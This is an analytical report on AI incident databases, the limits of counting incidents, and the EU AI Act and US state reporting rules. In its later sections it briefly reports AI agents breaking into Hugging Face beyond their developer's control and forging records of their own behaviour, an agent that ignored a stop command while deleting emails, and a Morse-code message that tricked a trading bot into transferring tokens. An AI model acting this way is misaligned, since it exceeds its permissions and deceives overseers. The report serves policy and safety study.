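The OECD's total is more than ten times as large, at about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The total can also fall, as it did from about 17,629 when the newest entry was dated September 14 to about 17,048 when the newest was dated September 16. A likely reason is that the OECD is reclassifying its older cases by a method it introduced in November 2024.

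The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share corrects for the growth of AI coverage, but it doesn't measure safety. It would drop if newspapers printed more articles about AI companies' stock prices, even if just as many people got hurt.

### Why a count is not a risk

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

reported incidents = true rate × exposure × chance of being reported

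The true rate is the number of harmful incidents per unit of use. Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times in one year, 1,000 of those uses lead to harm, and one in ten of the harmful uses is reported to the database. The next year, use triples and reports double.

| | First year | Second year, same chance of reporting | Second year, half the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million | 30 million |
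| Chance of being reported | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Reported incidents | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Actual incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Incidents per million uses | 100 | 67 | 133 |

Suppose the number of reports about a chatbot in a database falls from 300 to 200. The chatbot caused a third fewer incidents if the chance of reporting stayed the same, but a third more if that chance halved, and the report count alone can't distinguish the two cases.

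News coverage can make later incidents of the same kind more or less likely to be reported. A famous lawsuit prompts journalists to look for similar cases, while the hundredth voice-cloning scam may get no coverage. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harm.

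The proposed remedy is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods and compare how fast each grew. If the chance that an incident is reported is low but constant, it cancels out of the comparison. When the evidence is too weak to show a direction, the analyst must call the trend unclassifiable.

Deciding what to count is harder. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, representing two cases, and twelve for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most of the twelve describe individual people or safety tests. Nearly all of the increase in cases probably comes from three entries that each describe many users, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its user numbers. A company can therefore raise the recorded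 harm several thousandfold by publishing an estimate, without any change in its chatbot.

### Six phases and a test in California

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, look for something useful that incomplete counts might still show. During an epidemic, health agencies rarely know the true number of infections, but they can often tell whether an outbreak is growing or settling down, and they act on that. The paper defines six phases for a type of AI harm:

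| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate settles at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
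| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

The software corrects the counts for late reporting and, where data allow, for exposure and media attention. It then assigns each month a phase based on how far the count is from its average and whether the count has been rising over three months.

Driverless cars allow a test of this method. California requires companies that test such cars on its roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year (a separate system from the federal reports behind Waymo's crash rates). Abraham and colleagues classified the months twice, once from the AIID's incidents and once from California's collision reports. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

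kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so one could infer almost nothing from the AIID about the phase in California's records.

The test made agreement difficult, partly because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months while California had collisions in every month, so those months could not match. The phases matched in 13 of the remaining 39 months. The AIID's incidents also include crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas with a human driver in charge. The exact kappa is uncertain because the paper's dates span 74 months but its calculation uses 85. Still, the broad conclusion seems sound, because the monthly counts were also barely related, with a correlation of 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months did not raise the correlation much.

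The two records can move in opposite directions, as they did after a driverless taxi owned by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Cruise suspended its service, and its collisions in California's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents in the AIID rose somewhat over the following months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage. Someone relying on the AIID alone could have concluded that driverless cars became more dangerous just as a large part of the fleet left the road.

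Abraham and colleagues argue that human experts can do better than the software. They read the AIID's reports themselves rather than convening a panel, set aside the Tesla cases and focused on California. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They say two of these match important shifts in the data. The nearest shifts their software found in California's records were in December 2021, about six months before Cruise's arrival, and August 2023, about two months before its exit.

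This is weak evidence for expert panels, because the researchers knew the industry's history and had California's data. A fair test would give the reports to people who had not seen the answer. The researchers also recovered mainly exposure, meaning when companies put more or fewer cars on the road. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show whether each car became safer.

### Deepfakes

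No mandatory record exists for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for exposure, they used the stars (bookmarks) on eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake". The adjusted risk was low until March 2022, then rose and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months.

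The change from low to high appeared under many different settings, which supports it, but the details are less certain. In one check, the rise came in September 2021. The paper links it to two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appear to have come out in 2023, when the raw counts surged. The later period also met the six-phase criteria for "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues preferred "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure was reducing the risk at a structural level.

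The exposure estimate matters even more. A finer division of the same data shows 13.2 incidents a month from February to September 2025, more than in any earlier period. The adjusted risk was still close to its historical average, because the number of GitHub stars, used to estimate exposure, had grown so much. Stars reflect programmers' interest and are a poor guide to how many people make deepfakes with a commercial app. Without a better denominator, we can't tell whether deepfake tools had become less risky or the estimate overstated the growth in their use.

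The study also associates a TikTok policy from August 2020 with a large, statistically significant drop in risk. It compares the three months before the policy with the three months after, at a time when the AIID recorded about one deepfake incident every three or four months. The result probably rests on one or two incidents, so it is weak evidence for the paper's claim that early action by platforms worked.

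### How the maintainers answer the criticism

The people who run the databases largely accept the criticism about media bias. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative co-wrote both 2026 papers on the problem. The OECD calls its product a monitor of "media discourse" and says its cases are a subset of the real ones but a useful starting point. It is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, compares how much coverage different themes receive, which can be measured from news data.

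The AIID's editors also search for cases that the international press has missed. In mid-2026 Atherton worked backward through local reports of AI-generated media in Kosovo. At least 15 of the 148 new entries from May to July came from that search, including 14 of the 25 about political influence operations. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what he chose to research and do not measure how often harm occurs. The search made the collection more complete but trends over time harder to interpret, because incidents in Kosovo were much more likely to be added during those three months.

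Such warnings are easily lost. The February 2026 roundup called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study", according to Abraham and colleagues.

### What other industries do with voluntary reports

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes and near misses. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Analysts read the reports for hazards, such as a confusing runway sign, and alert whoever can fix them. They do not use the number of reports to calculate how often mistakes happen, so AI companies could adopt this method without exposure data. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability when they disclose near misses,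 but confidential reporting would also need an independent body that engineers trust.

Drug regulators check whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. The same comparison can be made for chatbots. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about chatbot A, including 60 about self-harm, and 9,000 reports about other chatbots, including 180 about self-harm. Self-harm accounts for 6% of the reports about chatbot A and 2% of the others, a ratio of three. Calculating this ratio doesn't require knowing how many people use each chatbot, because heavier use increases all kinds of reports together. The ratio can mislead if a lawsuit about self-harm prompts more self-harm reports about chatbot A alone. Regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

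This method needs many reports that name the product and describe the harm in standard terms. The AIID added only 11 entries on chatbots and personal harm between May and July 2026. Reports on deepfakes often don't identify the tool and include only the claim that somebody "purportedly" used AI.

Vaccine safety officials can go further and compare reports with the number of cases expected by chance, because they know roughly how many doses people have received and how common each illness is without the vaccine. In 1999, a voluntary American reporting system had received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants given a new rotavirus vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that, after 1.5 million doses, 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose. The count looked normal, but doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number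 could be much higher. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine while it investigated. Further studies confirmed an added risk of roughly one case in 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

Those studies compared vaccinated and unvaccinated infants. The CDC also works with health systems whose records show who received which vaccine, when, and what illnesses followed. AI has no equivalent for most harms, because chatbot companies hold the usage records, hospitals hold the diagnoses, and nobody routinely links them. Even the simpler calculation of expected cases would require companies to publish how many people use each version of a product, ideally by age.

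### What the databases are good for

A collection of incidents can reveal harms that nobody had thought to measure. In early 2026, scammers in Florida sent the owners of two missing dogs AI-generated pictures of their pets and asked for money to pay a vet. A company that monitors its image generator for violence and nudity would have no reason to flag a picture of a dog. Two cases are enough reason to start looking for this scam, though they don't show how common it is.

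Developers can also turn incidents into tests. In May 2026, a user reportedly used a Morse code message to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. Another developer can send its own agent the same kind of message, check whether it transfers money, and repeat the test with each new version.

A single well-documented case can disprove a claim that something cannot happen. In Incident 1542, an agent reportedly kept trying to delete the emails of a safety researcher at Meta after she told it to stop. If the report is accurate, a company can't assume that a typed command will always stop its agent.

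## The EU AI Act's monitoring duties and the methods available to meet them

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, obliges companies to look for problems in their released systems and report the serious ones, whereas public databases depend on what journalists and volunteers happen to report. Most of these monitoring and reporting duties concern high-risk systems, some of which are parts of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are intended for use in one of eight listed areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* explains. As of December 2026, most of the duties for high-risk systems still have no practical effect, and much of the guidance on how to fulfil them is late.

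### What the Act requires after release

The Act distinguishes between a system's provider, usually the company that develops it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the European Commission's current text of Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. These data must allow the provider to tell whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and, where relevant, analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

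Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or an incident affecting critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect the search for causes.

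Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and inform the provider immediately of any serious incident. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and job applicants that they are using such a system on them.

A general chatbot usually falls outside these rules because its intended purpose is not one of the listed uses. The language model behind it may fall under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models powerful or widespread enough to cause harm across society. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. They can show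 that they comply by following a code of practice until a European standard exists.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one of the Code's commitments requires a provider to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a provider has done both, but this process measure does not show how often the provider's model harms anyone.

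| Provision | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 72, providers | A written plan; data collection throughout the system's life | Indicators, thresholds, sample sizes, frequency of checks |
| Article 73, providers | Deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days | How much evidence makes a causal link reasonably likely |
| Article 26, deployers | Logs for at least six months; suspension if the system presents a risk | Which data to pass to the provider, and how often |
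| Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk | Model evaluations; incident reports to the AI Office | A number of days for reports; measures of harm in real use |

The Act sets deadlines but no error rates. This is reasonable because the same articles apply to exam-marking software and border control, and no single error rate would suit both. But it also lets two companies with similar products comply using different measures, so nobody can compare their results. Article 72 doesn't require them to publish those results, and Article 73 doesn't require them to state how much people used their systems. An authority that only counted incident reports therefore couldn't calculate a rate of incidents per use, which is also a problem with the public databases.

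Article 73 also covers fewer kinds of incident for medical devices. If a hospital's sepsis tool counts as a device under EU law, the AI Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A patient's death after a missed warning would fall under the separate rules for medical devices.

### What was due and what arrived

The Act set deadlines for the Commission to explain these duties before companies had to meet them, but the Commission missed several of the deadlines.

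| Item | Original date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on reporting serious incidents | 2 August 2025 | Draft published 26 September 2025; no final version appears to have followed |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft published 19 May 2026 |
| Binding template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 | Abandoned; guidance with a voluntary template due by 2 September 2027 |
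| Harmonised standards | Needed before the duties applied | In May 2026, three in public draft and most still in preparation |
| Requirements for high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

Harmonised standards are technical documents written by the European standards bodies. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. The three that had reached public draft cover risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

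The European Parliament and Council set the new dates in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the high-risk requirements would have applied. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, and states that compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

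The Omnibus also replaced the planned binding template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one. The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a template listing what every plan had to include. The Parliament and Council argue that a voluntary template lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable, but a binding list could have required every provider to record the same few things, such as the number of people affected and the version in use. The new template will also come late. If the Commission meets its deadline, providers of recruitment tools will have three months to use it before the requirements apply.

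The amended dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* show that the Omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act. Articles 72 and 73 are not in those sections, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they have almost nothing to apply to yet, because the postponed sections contain both the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the requirements that a provider has to check. Deployers' duties under Article 26 are also postponed.

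Older systems get further relief. If a provider puts a recruitment tool on sale in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until the provider significantly changes its design. Tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave an old design alone, even when a redesign would make it safer. As a result, the first monitoring data under the Act will also come mostly from new and redesigned systems, which may be more or less safe than those already in use.

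The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. The Commission has published an incident reporting template for these models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, though *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests it may not have been required to. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act.

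### What practitioners say about the methods

A provider that wanted to start monitoring today would find little agreement on how to do it. The best evidence is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study of monitoring practice published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

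The study divides monitoring into six categories:

| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does its infrastructure provide a consistent service? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? |
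| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? |

Article 72 formally calls for compliance monitoring, but a provider cannot show that its system meets a legal requirement for accuracy without measuring how well the system works. The provider therefore faces the difficulties of monitoring both compliance and functionality. Participants who discussed compliance mostly wanted to know what to monitor, and those who discussed functionality mostly wanted to know how to monitor it.

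Their most general complaint was the lack of trusted standards. One participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Existing standards do not meet this need, and one paper in the review found that the international standards it assessed define an AI system differently from the EU AI Act. Participants also asked what baseline to start from and how large a deviation should trigger a response, neither of which the Act specifies.

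Poor information sharing was another theme. A model's developer often does not know how people use it unless the company that built a product on it shares that information. That company may have promised its customers privacy, or its logs may contain personal data that it cannot legally share. Rao and colleagues also report that operators often lack ground truth, the correct answers needed to check a system's output. Hospitals face the same problem when they check a tool for drift.

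NIST's *New Report* lists open questions about monitoring that include how often to do it, whether it should depend on the level of risk, and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

The study records which problems people raised, but not how many organisations have them or how much harm they cause. The workshops were about the difficulties of monitoring, so the experts who attended would naturally describe difficulties. The workshops also took place before OpenAI checked its forecasts against real use and before most of the large hospital studies of Epic's second sepsis model appeared.

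Rao and colleagues call best practices and validated methods "nascent". Gauci (2026) makes a stronger claim in the legal commentary *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, writing that no validated methods, agreed metrics or standardised processes exist for AI systems in operation. That is too broad. Crash rates per mile are a well-developed measure for driverless cars, and hospitals can measure a sepsis tool's accuracy by running it without showing clinicians the output. But providers lack a method that works across products, and for many products nobody has yet adapted an existing one. Gauci is right that the Act's duties go further than the guidance on how to fulfil them.

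### A monitoring plan for a recruitment tool

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might have 100 customers, each receiving 500 applications a year. These employers decide whom to interview after seeing the rankings. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 a new tool of this kind will need a monitoring plan.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published guides that could help with the first draft. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, Guide 13 recommends software that records indicators and raises an alert when they change suddenly. It also recommends regular tests of response time, capacity for large volumes of data, and accuracy at specific tasks. The guide also recommends that the people supervising the system have basic training in how it works. Guide 14 covers incident reports and repeats the Act's deadlines.

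Our company can set up much of this in a few weeks. It can record response times, the share of applications with missing information, the spread of scores, and how often recruiters overrule the ranking. With nearly 1,000 applications a week, a sudden jump in any of these will soon be visible. But none of these measures show whether the tool treats people fairly, because a tool could respond instantly, never crash, and still rank every applicant over 50 too low.

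The accuracy test is harder. Guide 13's examples include recognising objects in images, where a person can supply the right answer, but no one finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. If the company checks the tool's rankings only against the performance of people it hired, it will never discover the good candidates whom the tool ranked at the bottom.

To measure discrimination, the company could compare how often applicants from different groups get an interview. It needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and employers may never have asked. EU data protection law also restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. Until July 2026, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect bias, and only in exceptional cases with strict safeguards. The Omnibus gave employers and other deployers the same permission.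 Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the changes that companies should prioritise. Employers may still lack the data, since applicants can decline to answer.

Suppose employers interview 20% of majority applicants and 16% of minority applicants. The minority's rate is four fifths of the majority's, a ratio American regulators use as a rough threshold for concern. The Act sets no such threshold. The table shows how many applications the company would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this relative size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The figures for hires are based on hiring rates of 2% for majority applicants and 1.6% for minority applicants.

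| Comparison | Applications needed | Time if everyone states their group | Time if 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, minority is 10% of applicants | About 8,000 | 2 months | 6 months |
| Interviews, minority is 2% of applicants | About 38,000 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| Hires, minority is 10% of applicants | About 100,000 | 2 years | Nearly 7 years |

A provider can measure the discrimination rate within months for a large minority, but needs years for a small one. A single employer with 500 applications a year would need 16 years for even the easiest comparison, so the provider has to pool data from many customers. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider "where relevant", but neither obliges an employer to share records of whom it interviewed. The provider should therefore make this an obligation in its sales contracts.

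If minority applicants apply more often for the most competitive jobs, their pooled interview rate will be lower even if the tool is fair within each job. The company should therefore compare applicants for the same job and then combine the results. It also needs a baseline of recruiters' decisions without the tool, because recruiters may already have favoured the same group. Employers could collect one by having the tool rank applicants for a few months while hiding the rankings from recruiters, as some hospitals did with the sepsis model.

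A faster check needs no sensitive data from real applicants. The company can give the tool pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or age, and compare the scores. A thousand pairs might take an afternoon. This isolates the effect of the name or age, but it misses indirect discrimination, such as when the tool gives lower scores for career breaks that more women than men have taken. Because the CVs are invented, the check can supplement data from real use but cannot replace them.

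The table also gives some indication of how often the company should monitor the tool. The company can watch the technical indicators every day, but testing for discrimination every month would be a mistake. Even if the tool were perfectly fair, a 5% risk of a false alarm in each monthly test would mean a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. The company could test every six months instead, or use a method designed for repeated testing. If it retrains the tool every quarter, only the first comparison in the table can be completed on a single version, and only if nearly everyone states their group.

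Employers also have to keep the right records for long enough. The Act requires them to keep logs for at least six months, but the comparison for a small minority takes at least nine. An employer that deletes each log after six months will have destroyed the first three months of evidence by the time the comparison is finished. The plan should include a request to keep logs longer and the reason for it, because data protection law discourages companies from keeping personal data without one.

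Finally, the plan has to state when a gap becomes a serious incident. Unlawful discrimination can breach fundamental rights, so Article 73 may apply, giving the provider 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident. But a gap in interview rates emerges gradually. After two weeks and about 2,000 applications, a fair tool would produce a gap the size of the one in our example by chance about 9% of the time. The Act does not specify whether such a result establishes a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link. If the company waits for the conventional 5% level, it may report later than lawmakers intended, but reporting every 9% result would send the authorities many false alarms. The company should set its threshold in the plan beforehand so that it can't choose a convenient one after seeing the figures.

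### When several systems cause the harm

The recruitment example assumes a single tool, but an employer may use several. One system might choose who sees the job advertisement, a second might rank the CVs, and a third might score recorded interviews. Suppose each passes women at 90% of the rate for men. Each provider can then report a ratio above four fifths, but women get through all three stages at 73% of the men's rate (0.9³).

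Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026) that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents assumes one system, one event and one cause, and so overlooks harm caused by interactions between systems. Their examples include pricing software at German petrol stations, where programs reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement, and the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading reduced the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. They also criticise the draft for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents.

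The objection applies more to the guidance than to the Act. Article 72 already requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", and Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, so a provider can't avoid the duty to report merely because its system was one of several causes. According to another Mondaq article, *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification go further and treat connected systems as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

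These provisions do not supply the data. In the recruitment chain, each provider sees its own stage, and only the employer can compare the people who saw the advertisement with those who got the job. The problem is worse for pricing software, because the systems belong to competitors and no company can see the whole market. The ordinary test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a given system. If any two of three programs would have been enough to push up the price, removing one would not have prevented the harm, so none of them counts as a cause under this test. A regulator would have to compare whole markets with and without such software, and only a public authority is likely to have both the access and the incentive to do that.

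The Hugging Face breach raises the same difficulty within a single company. The agents recruited one another, so a search for one responsible agent would have missed what happened. OpenAI held all the agents' transcripts, but when agents from different companies work together, somebody will have to match logs across those companies, and the Act doesn't assign that task to anyone.

### Whether rules should wait for methods

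The delay in the Omnibus is based on the view that rules should wait until companies have the means to follow them. The strongest reason for this view is that people who are required to measure something will measure what is easy if they don't know what to measure. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the streetlight effect, in which people search where data are plentiful, and Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. A recruitment company under pressure to file a plan could fill it with response times and never examine who gets interviews. Authorities would then receive plans that left applicants no better protected. Methods imposed too early might also be hard to change later.

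The opposing view is that companies develop monitoring methods because they have to. Some evidence for this comes from the same workshops, where participants said that customers will not pay extra for monitoring, that developers lack incentives to report incidents, and that companies have reasons to hide information that would be useful to the public but embarrassing to them. If this view is right, a regulator that waits for the industry to produce methods may wait a long time.

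The cases of driverless cars and hospitals suggest that legal duties make safety monitoring more likely. Waymo's public comparison with human drivers uses crash reports that companies must file by law. The first Epic sepsis model went years without a thorough independent test because nobody had a duty to do one, even though the method existed. These cases don't prove the link, since crashes are much easier to count than missed diagnoses, and Waymo had a commercial interest in publishing good results.

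Companies sometimes develop methods voluntarily because they need them to improve their products. OpenAI forecast misbehaviour and checked its forecasts, and Anthropic built a system for studying private conversations, though no law required either. But companies also choose what to measure and when to publish, and they have less reason to look for harms to people who aren't their customers, such as rejected applicants.

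The Act's history gives some support to both sides. The European standards bodies are writing their AI standards because the Commission asked for them under the Act, so the law did prompt work on methods. But the standards bodies missed their deadline, and the Commission was late with its own guidance too.

The argument for waiting is much stronger for some duties than for others. A regulator can't sensibly set a maximum discrimination rate before anyone knows how to measure it or how often human recruiters discriminate. But even without an agreed method, a company can log which version of a tool ranked each applicant, count how many people the tool ranked, and record the employer's decision. Keeping these records is a small burden compared with the harm of not having them, because any later method will need them and nobody can recreate them afterwards. It would therefore make sense to require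 records first and set thresholds once the data show what is achievable.

The Omnibus postponed the duty to keep logs along with the rest of Article 26, so an employer that begins using a ranking tool in 2026 has no duty under the Act to keep logs showing how the tool ranked applicants in its first year of use.

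## Incident reporting rules after the agent breaches of 2026

The EU has postponed most of its requirements for high-risk AI systems, but California's reporting law was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. State officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. In the autumn, the federal government demanded that companies disclose such incidents, although it had no law requiring them to.

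### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires all frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, to report incidents. Some of its other duties apply only to companies with $500 million in annual revenue, although CalMatters (2025) describes the whole law as targeting only those companies.

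A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports, but the office has to review only those from developers.

The report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Companies don't have to report how much people used the model, so the state can count reported incidents but can't calculate how often they occur relative to use. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Officials may pass them to other agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets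 and security.

The office must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised summary every year. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson later said SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

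The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, two of which depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

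| Kind of incident | Facts of the breach | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), causing death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no known harm near the required scale | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Agents acted outside OpenAI's control, with no reported injuries | No |
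| Deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents faked records of their own behaviour | Arguable |

The fourth kind requires no injury, so the state's position is weakest there. It excludes deception only during a test designed to elicit that deception, which is a narrower exception than Mission Local's summary of the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. However, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research found only small, easily spotted forgeries, and an official could reasonably decide that these did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow gave his answer before the investigators published those findings in late August, so the state had reason to reconsider the question.

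The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, so it made no difference that the agents were still in testing. The whistleblower chapter of the same act, reproduced by FindLaw, has a slightly wider definition that includes property damage as well as injury. But the damage must result from access to a model's weights, so even that definition would not clearly cover the breach.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but now want the state to strengthen SB 53. California's attorney general has announced an investigation, which does not depend on whether OpenAI had to file a report.

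*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The EU's definition of a serious incident sets no minimum number of casualties, and a single death is enough. But Hennis argues that OpenAI may not have been required to report to the EU either, so the company may have done so more out of caution than because the EU has a better threshold. GovAI adds that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

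### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed laws on frontier models, including New York's RAISE Act. A dash in the table means that a detail is missing, not that there is no duty.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Planned to follow California's wording closely | – |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, as announced at signing | – |
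| Independent audit | Not required | In the 2025 bill; uncertain after the planned rewrite | Every year |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits from 2028 |

The starting dates come from Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and CalMatters reported at the time that the state would largely rewrite it to match California's language. If New York also adopts California's definition of an incident, it will receive the same few reports, but sooner, because its deadline is shorter. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall below New York's reporting threshold too.

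An independent auditor could find incidents that a company overlooked or decided not to report. California lawmakers have little way of knowing how often incidents go unreported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### The federal response

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. It does not require the companies to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

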